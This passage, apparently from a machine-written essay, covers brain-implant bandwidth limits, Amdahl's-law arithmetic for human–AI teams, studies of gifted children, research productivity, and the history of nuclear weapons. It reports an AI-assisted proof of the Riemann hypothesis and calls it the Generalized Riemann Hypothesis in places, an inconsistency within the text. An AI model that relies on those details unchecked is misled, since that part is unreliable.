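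Even the scene Bashkansky imagines for 2027 stays within the limit. Twenty-two words in 10 seconds is 132 words a minute, or 11 bits per second by the same arithmetic. The user saves the effort of composing a request because the software works it out from a glance and a vague annoyance. Much of that gain comes from a model that guesses well, and a good AI assistant could make some of the same guesses by watching the screen.

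Critics have challenged the figure of 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech estimate is higher than 13 largely because it treats each syllable as predictable only from the one before, ignoring most of the context a listener uses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit may hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. If they are right, an implant might help a person control a complicated robotic body but would do less for research or planning, which are deliberate.

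People who build implants accept a limit of roughly this size. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, puts human behaviour below 50 bits per second. He rates speech, which he considers one of the most complex things people do, at about 40. His company says in *Think Fast* that its device can transfer over 200 bits per second. The two numbers are compatible because a device may need spare capacity to pick a clear signal out of noisy neurons, but it can't send decisions that its user hasn't made yet.

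This leaves some room for improvement. Someone who types 40 words a minute sends about 3 bits per second and could go four times faster by dictating. A silent interface as fast as speech would make that speed possible in open-plan offices and on trains. If the true limit is 40 bits per second rather than 10, a further three- or fourfold gain may be possible. Jiang expects a similar pattern, with real gains early on that then diminish, because the user still has to form and confirm each intention. A thousandfold gain would require people to finish thoughts far faster than they can speak or type them, and no experiment has found that they do.

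### How much faster a shared task would go

Suppose a task would take a person 100 hours alone. AI can do 90 hours of that work 100 times faster, but the person must spend the other 10 hours saying what they want, reading the results and choosing between options. The AI's part takes 0.9 hours and the person's takes 10, so the task takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than the person working alone. If an implant doubles the person's speed, their part takes 5 hours and the task takes 5.9, about 17 times faster than the person working alone.

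Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *h* of the work passes through a person whom an implant speeds up *s* times, and AI does the rest *a* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*h*/*s* + (1 − *h*)/*a*). With AI 100 times faster than a person, it gives:

| Share that must pass through the person | Speed-up without an implant | Speed-up if an implant doubles the person's speed |
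| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 17 |
| 1% | 50 | 67 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 |

The implant is most useful while people still do much of the work. It becomes less useful as AI improves, and useless once AI can do the work without people. Better AI can also substitute for the implant. An assistant that needed the person for 5% of the task instead of 10% would make the whole task about 17 times faster without surgery.

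The assumption that an implant doubles the person's speed is generous. Most of those 10 hours might go on reading and thinking. If only 2 were spent typing, an implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the total from 10.9 hours to 8.9 and raise the speed-up from 9 times to 11. Quoting a device's speed as a gain in productivity ignores the share of the work that the device doesn't speed up.

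A mind copied into a computer might think faster than the original, whereas an implant doesn't make the brain itself any faster.

### How well people and AI work together now

The arithmetic also relies on the person's share of the work improving the result, but often it hasn't. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images.

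People can lower the score by overruling AI at the wrong times. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of them. If the AI would have been right on 15 of those and the doctor is right on 12, the pair gets 87. A faster link wouldn't help, because the doctor misjudges when to trust the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's, but the pattern they found is still discouraging for merging, since AI now beats people at more tasks.

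People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust users' own reports of how much any kind of merging with AI, including implants, helps them.

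Close use of AI may also weaken people's own skills. A 2025 study in Poland followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study wasn't randomized, and the doctors' workload or patients may also have changed. Randomized experiments on learners have found similar effects. In a 2026 study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help scored 50% on a test of it, compared with 67% for those who learned without AI.

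AI can make people more capable while they have it but less capable without it, and how they use it affects the size of that loss. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, published in 2025, those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

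### What the mathematician did in the Riemann proof

The most impressive result so far from a person working with AI is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026. He said he discovered the proof "working with Claude", the company's AI (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

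Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler mathematical setting and guided it to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's main contribution seems to have been choosing where to look. Making that choice well takes years of study, even though communicating it takes very little information.

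An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what Claude did with less guidance. Anthropic had asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important solutions of a certain equation lie on one line. Claude didn't resolve it, but along the way it proved that at least 67.2% of the solutions do lie on the line. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches. The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that those methods offered no path to the full hypothesis.

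Alpöge may not account for the whole difference between the two attempts, because Claude may also have improved in between. A fair test of his contribution would give the same model the same problem without him. The case shows that a person could still contribute to a major discovery in November 2026, but it is weaker evidence of how much the contribution mattered.

People could know that the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was right without reading it, because its roughly 17 million lines are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran four machine checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Understanding the proof takes longer. Within two days Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with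 the help of three AI systems, but the draft still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

Human reading speed is an obstacle here. Someone looking at one line of the proof every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than three years to get through it, or more than a year and a half with an implant that doubled their pace. On 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, which Rubinstein's computers also confirmed. A person without the implant could look through that version in about 42 hours, so shortening the proof saved far more time than doubling the reader's speed would have.

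## Whether greater intelligence would solve harder problems and prevent stagnation

More intelligent people would probably solve some important problems sooner. They would help most in fields like mathematics, where researchers can check an idea without growing cells or building a reactor, and much less in fields where progress depends on slow experiments. A one-time rise in intelligence would postpone economic stagnation by years or decades but not prevent it.

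### How much depends on a few very able people

Advocates of enhancement argue that many problems remain unsolved for lack of an idea, and that a few people produce a large share of the ideas. Researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very fast AI progress. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives, through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water.

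That estimate credits the scientists with every life their discoveries saved, which is too generous. Suppose a treatment saves 2 million lives a year and someone else would have found it five years later. The discoverer's contribution is then 10 million lives, even if the treatment saves 200 million over a century. Ten million lives is still an enormous contribution for one career. But estimates of enhancement's benefits should be discounted in the same way, since enhancement would often bring forward discoveries that people would have made anyway.

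Output isn't a pure measure of ability either. A scientist who succeeds early attracts better students and more money, so a small initial advantage can grow into a large gap in output.

### What became of mathematically precocious children

The best evidence on what very high ability is worth comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented Americans. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) explains that the study's researchers found most participants by giving the SAT, a university entrance exam, to children of about 12. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish between very able children, who get nearly everything right, but the SAT is hard enough to spread out their scores.

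Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, followed up 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. By their mid-thirties, more than half had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law, compared with about a quarter of two earlier cohorts drawn from the top 1% and about 1% of the general population.

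Differences in ability mattered within the top 1% too. In the top quarter of that group, 13.2% earned a patent, nearly three times the 4.8% in the bottom quarter. On the bell curve, the average members of those two quarters are about 11 IQ points apart, though the conversion is rough because the SAT isn't an IQ test.

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park and colleagues (2008) followed 1,586 participants for more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that the highest scorers don't achieve more simply because they stay at university longer. The study's directors, Lubinski and Benbow (2021), report similar findings after also allowing for the quality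 of the university.

These results count against the threshold hypothesis, the popular idea that extra intelligence stops mattering for creative work above some level, often put at an IQ of 120. If the hypothesis were true, raising the intelligence of people already above that level would not improve their creative work. Wai and Brown reviewed the research and found little consistent support for the hypothesis.

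Another study found similar results. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) traced 259 equally gifted children from a separate programme at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents.

Most of the top 1% do not become great discoverers, however. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed up 1,650 participants from the 1970s about four decades later. Only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Together the participants had published 7,572 articles and secured 681 patents, an average of fewer than five articles and less than half a patent each.

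### Ability or opportunity

The study can't separate the effect of ability from the effects of what comes with it, because nobody can assign children at random to be more or less intelligent. High scorers received invitations to summer courses that covered a year of school material in three weeks, so a high score may have helped partly by giving them access to such opportunities. Wai and Brown describe another analysis of the same participants, in which those who had taken up more scientific and mathematical opportunities before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability.

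Interest and training matter as well. Lubinski and colleagues compared people whose childhood test scores were in the top 0.01% with former graduate students from leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. The former graduate students, who were not selected by childhood test score, were almost twice as likely to have a patent (26.6% against 14.5%).

Some of the measured success also came at other people's expense. A university with one vacancy hires one mathematician however able the applicants are, so the number of tenured posts would stay the same if everyone gained 11 IQ points. Patents and papers are better evidence, although some only show that one person reached a result before a rival did.

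Across the general population, the correlation between ability and creative achievement in science is only about 0.19, according to a meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite. Ability therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in achievement (0.19 squared). Critics of enhancement could fairly quote this number, but it still allows for large differences at the top. At this correlation, someone four standard deviations above average in ability has about a 5.5% chance of being in the top 1% for achievement, more than five times the usual chance. The true link is probably stronger, because most of the studies relied on people's own reports of their achievements, and errors in such reports weaken the correlation.

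Ability very likely causes part of the advantage, since the advantage persists among people with the same degree. But anyone who forecast that 11 extra points would triple a country's inventions would be assuming that ability causes the whole difference, and ignoring that people compete for jobs and for credit for being first.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a simple model of what research does for growth:

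growth = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is roughly the number of researchers, and research productivity is the growth each one produces. If a million researchers once kept the economy growing at 2% a year and it now takes 2 million, research productivity has halved.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

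An increase in researchers' effectiveness works like an increase in their number. If enhancement multiplies their effectiveness by *m*, it offsets 13 × log₂(*m*) years of decline:

| Increase in researchers' effectiveness | Years of decline offset |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 4.9 |
| Doubling | 13 |
| Sevenfold | 36 |
| Hundredfold | 86 |

The 5% row matches the earlier estimate of how many more people would score above 145 if every American IVF baby were selected, and the sevenfold row matches the estimate for everyone gaining 10 points. If people above 145 did all the research, IVF selection would add less than a year and the universal gain about 36 years. They do only part of it, so 36 years is optimistic for a 10-point gain.

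The benefit of a 30% rise would last beyond the five years. If research effort keeps growing fast enough to hold growth at 2%, better researchers would speed growth up for a while. They would also use up the easier ideas faster, so growth would settle back to 2%. The economy would stay about five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, making people about 10% richer. That is a large benefit, but ideas would still get harder to find.

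Preventing stagnation through enhancement alone would take repeated gains. If the number of researchers stayed constant and generations were 26 years apart, each generation would have to be four times as effective as the one before. Without enhancement or more researchers, growth of 2% would fall to 1% in 13 years and 0.5% in 26. So far the number of researchers has kept rising, and Forethought estimates that worldwide research effort is growing by a little under 5% a year. But populations in many countries are starting to shrink, and a country can't increase the share of its workers in research forever.

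The 13-year figure has two weaknesses. Measured productivity could fall because scientists spend more time on grant applications, in which case better institutions would help more than greater intelligence. Steady percentage growth is also a demanding standard, because 2% growth adds ten times as much output once the economy is ten times larger. Researchers may be adding as much as ever in absolute terms even as their measured productivity falls.

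AI could do far more than biological enhancement to prevent stagnation. Forethought estimated in 2025 that once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, their contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if existing trends held. It expected a century of technological progress within a decade. Even if growth is much slower, children selected as embryos today would add little to progress by the time they start work around 2050. Biological enhancement is therefore mostly useful against stagnation as insurance, in case AI progress stalls or governments halt it.

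### Whether a stalled civilization is in danger

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation is dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes. Staying still tires the climber out, so the only safe course is to keep going to the top. A civilization that stopped at today's technology would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to engineer diseases, and might never develop good defences against them.

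Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell modeled this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). At each level of technology, the world runs some yearly risk of catastrophe. Faster growth means less time at each level. It also makes people richer. Another dollar of consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. With sensible policy, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls, much as pollution has in some countries that grew rich, and faster growth gets the world past the peak sooner.

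The longer an extinction risk lasts, the more it can reduce humanity's chance of survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2% until someone develops a technology that removes the danger. If that takes 50 years, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving until then. If it takes 100, the chance is 82%. If progress stops and the danger remains for 1,000 years, the chance of surviving that period is 14%.

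This treats all the danger as state risk. Step risk, the danger of making a transition, doesn't shrink when people hurry. Suppose introducing the protective technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 50-year path is still safer, with an 81% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 74% for the 100-year path. But if haste doubles the step risk to 20%, the faster path's chance drops to 72%, making the slower path safer.

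Growth may not lead to lasting safety, because each new level of technology may bring its own weapons. Governments may not spend sensibly on safety even when they can afford to. A stagnant world could also reduce its risks without new discoveries, for example by dismantling weapons.

MacAskill himself co-wrote Forethought's paper, which warns that progress can outrun decision-making. In its thought experiment, the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This is a stronger objection to using AI for research than to human enhancement, because AI can speed up laboratories without changing politicians, whereas enhanced people could also go into politics.

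The growth argument is strong against a permanent halt, because even a small yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain if it lasts long enough. The argument is much weaker as a case for the fastest possible progress, because whether to make the same advances over 50 years or 100 depends on the risks of each advance, which nobody has measured.

### Where thinking isn't the obstacle

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself. In a 2008 essay titled "Thinkism", he argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard. Someone has to do experiments on living things, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells or patients respond faster. Materials and money also limit research, since a physicist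 with a brilliant design for a particle accelerator still needs a tunnel to house it and funding to build it.

Kelly is right that thinking can't replace experiments, but it can make them more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If researchers understood disease well enough to raise that to one in five, the same number of trials would give patients twice as many new drugs, though no trial would be shorter. How much of this understanding researchers could gain without more data is an open question, and it's what Kelly and the optimists really disagree about.

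AI partly tests whether greater intelligence would solve harder problems, because it has given scientists a lot of extra thinking in a short time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

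About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, over the previous two years. Checking AI's work also takes time, which Codreanu called a verification tax in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Among scientists who saved time, nearly half spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would leave someone who saves seven hours with about five.

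The obstacle varies by field. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, which is one reason a mathematician working with AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis. Biologists who predict what a protein does still have to make it and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

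These are scientists' own reports, and the METR trial of programmers showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. Hall adds that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Both problems make the seven-hour figure less reliable than the reported growth in the backlog of untested ideas, which enthusiasts have little reason to invent. The survey didn't measure whether the ideas were good, though Codreanu suspects many are worth testing.

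A bigger backlog of ideas can still help a laboratory, but, as with embryo selection, only as far as someone can predict which candidates will succeed. More intelligent scientists might contribute most by choosing the right ten experiments out of 200.

Institutional obstacles are harder to overcome with intelligence. A scientist gets little credit for building a dataset that others use, so good data stay scarce in many fields. A more intelligent scientist would face the same incentives and might be even better at choosing work that earns more credit.

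Evidence about what scientists expect from AI deserves less weight than evidence about results. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and at least two of Liao, Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI. They also warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. A widely discussed 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in research still turns up in older articles, but it deserves no weight. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data, as an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) explains.

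### Whether ability raises ambition

People who can do more don't necessarily attempt more. In the 2006 follow-up of children from the top 0.01% in ability, fewer than half had become scientists, engineers or university teachers. Others went into medicine, law and business, and incomes above $250,000 were much more common among them than among the former graduate students. These are successful lives, but most don't involve pursuing goals humanity can't yet reach.

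The same people varied widely in how much they wanted to work, and their exceptional ability didn't come with an exceptional willingness to work long hours. When asked how many hours a week they would put into their ideal job, the men averaged 53 and the women 50. The standard deviation for the men was about 12 hours, so roughly one in six would have worked about 41 hours or fewer. The former graduate students gave similar averages.

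*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* draws on young people in the top 1% of ability. It concludes that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. Children who are better at mathematics than at language, for example, tend to go into science. An enhancement that raised one ability more than another might change which goals people pursue, as well as how well they pursue them.

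Greater ability could still raise ambition indirectly, by making hard goals worth attempting. Suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project, with a 90% chance of producing something worth 10 points, and a bold one, with a 5% chance of producing something worth 100. The safe project is worth 9 points on average and the bold one 5. If greater ability doubles the bold project's chance of success, its average value rises to 10 and it becomes the better choice. But if greater ability also lets the scientist finish three safe projects in the same time, those are worth 27 points on average, and playing safe is still better. The effect on ambition therefore depends on which kind of project greater ability helps more.

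So far AI seems to have made safe projects easier more quickly than ambitious ones. Gamble reports that most scientists in Codreanu's survey saw greater ambition and broader research agendas in their fields, yet about half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Scientists presumably know their own projects better than their fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions and found a similar pattern. According to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

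Enhanced people might behave differently, since they would bring their greater ability to every project instead of only the tasks a tool does well. But they would still need jobs and grants, which usually reward a steady supply of finished work.

### When machines can do the hardest part

Greater capability can also make people aim lower if it belongs to someone or something else. In October 2026 three doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months, while 9% said more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% more motivated.

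Participation was voluntary, so worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer, a limitation that Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* also reports. Although 81% had at least considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to. However, they all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may have worried them more.

The survey is about machines, but enhanced people could have a similar effect. A student of ordinary talent who expects to compete with strongly enhanced colleagues might reasonably choose another career. Much of the appeal of research is finding the answer yourself. Over three quarters of those who answered the question said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on, even though mathematics as a whole would gain.

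Other mathematicians are more hopeful. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Baker (2026) describes using AI to prove new theorems in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, and calls it a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career". That qualification matters because an established professor doesn't have to compete for a first job. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think the profession can adapt by giving less credit for being first and more for understanding and judgement. They propose that universities consider talks and discussions as well as papers when hiring. If departments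 did this, young mathematicians would have less reason for gloom.

The game of Go shows how AI changed experts' behaviour rather than their mood. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They found that after AI began beating the best humans in 2016, the players made better decisions and more often tried moves that nobody had played before. Yet Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo that year, retired in 2019 and gave AI's superiority as a reason. Mathematics could change in both ways, with fewer people entering the field and those who remain attempting more. The number of students who start mathematics doctorates over the next few years will be a better guide than the survey or the interviews.

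## What nuclear weapons show about knowledge that brings power and danger

Nuclear weapons show that very intelligent people can create a danger they can't remove, and can misjudge how their own creation works. The weapons are weaker evidence that more intelligence makes the world more dangerous overall, because much of the danger came from rivalry between states and because other great discoveries turned out far better.

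### From an idea to a bomb

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard soon thought of a way to do it. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can easily enter an atom's nucleus. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would keep doubling. About 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take roughly a millionth of a second.

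Szilard patented the idea before he knew which element would work, and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, he asked physicists abroad not to publish their neutron measurements, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs within months. In August 1939, Szilard wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that Einstein's letters mentioned Carl von Weizsäcker, a nuclear physicist with close ties to the German government, raising the fear that Germany had already started work on a bomb.

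Once the United States committed to building a bomb, the work went fast. A small group of theorists, including Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, met at Berkeley in July 1942. There Emil Konopinski suggested using tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as a fusion fuel, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The new laboratory at Los Alamos held its first conference in April 1943. The conference agenda, reproduced in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), already covered topics from basic physics to the damage a bomb would do. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert 27 months later, on 16 July 1945.

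Few projects have gathered as much ability in one place as Los Alamos did. Robert Oppenheimer directed the science, Bethe headed the theorists, and Enrico Fermi ran a division that also studied hydrogen bombs (*John Ward*, 2020). The mathematician John von Neumann helped model the explosive lenses that squeezed the bomb's core (*The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, 2021). But Los Alamos took only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion, while about 84% went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The bomb needed a state that could build factories on that scale as well as exceptional physicists.

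### One calculation that was right and one that was wrong

Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether a bomb could end life on Earth. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could make more nitrogen fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Konopinski and others calculated that this wouldn't happen, because air that hot would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that hours before the test, Fermi still jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world.

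Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the full argument in a report in 1946, after several bombs had already exploded. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and thought further work highly desirable. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reasonably doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

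A figure like Compton's leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose experts of this quality make a serious mistake in 1 such calculation in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those mistakes hides a catastrophe. The risk from mistakes alone is then 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

Eight years after the report, American weapon designers did make a serious mistake. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the bomb yielded 15 (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

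Its fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers relied on the first of these two reactions and overlooked the importance of the second:

- lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium
- lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron

Tritium fuses readily with deuterium, as Konopinski had suggested in 1942, and each fusion releases energy and a fast neutron. Fast neutrons also broke apart the lithium-7, which the designers had expected to be almost inert, so this 60% of the lithium produced tritium too. That reaction also releases a neutron, which can cause more reactions. The additional fusion split more of the uranium around the fuel.

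Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that the number of deaths is disputed. He is glad that the experts were wrong about lithium-7 and right about nitrogen.

Two predictions are too few to give an error rate, but both were vulnerable to the same kind of error. The Bravo designers left out a reaction, and the 1946 report had warned that a missing process might undermine its own conclusion. More intelligent designers might have thought of the lithium-7 reaction, but measuring what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 would have been a more reliable way to find it.

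### Rivals, arsenals and near-misses

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who had passed on the design. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who hadn't heard about the test still thought it would most likely happen in mid-1953. Seven more states followed. The warhead numbers below are estimates for early 2026 from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that has since been updated.

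| State | First test | Warheads, including retired ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 |
| Total | | 12,187 |

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and has fallen by 83% since. It is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, so the decline overstates the recent improvement (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). About 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's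 *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been close calls. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain had lost contact with Moscow and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though witnesses' accounts differ.

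On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and radar on the ground had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

Nielsen credits each man with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. This slightly overstates the case, because one torpedo might not have led to all-out war and Petrov had no power to launch anything himself. But both episodes depended heavily on one person's judgement under pressure. Petrov's good reasoning is also slight evidence for the optimists, since he had to recognise a machine's mistake within minutes.

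### The scientists who tried to limit the danger

Some of the scientists who made the bomb foresaw what would follow. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Franck Report predicted an arms race and estimated that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

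The forecast was good, but the United States didn't follow the advice. Five days later another panel of scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Some of the best physicists alive had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, so greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily have settled it.

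Castle Bravo led to more protest, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban tests. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, who had doubted in *Icarus* that science would make people kinder, issued a manifesto with Einstein and nine others asking governments to give up war. The nine included Joliot-Curie, who had declined to keep his measurements secret in 1939. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control.

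The Cuban crisis frightened governments into acting. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Many others, such as Japan and Germany, have the skill and money to build them but have chosen not to. Haldane had hoped that science would magnify an evil until people put an end to it. In this case people only limited the evil, after a crisis that might have ended much worse.

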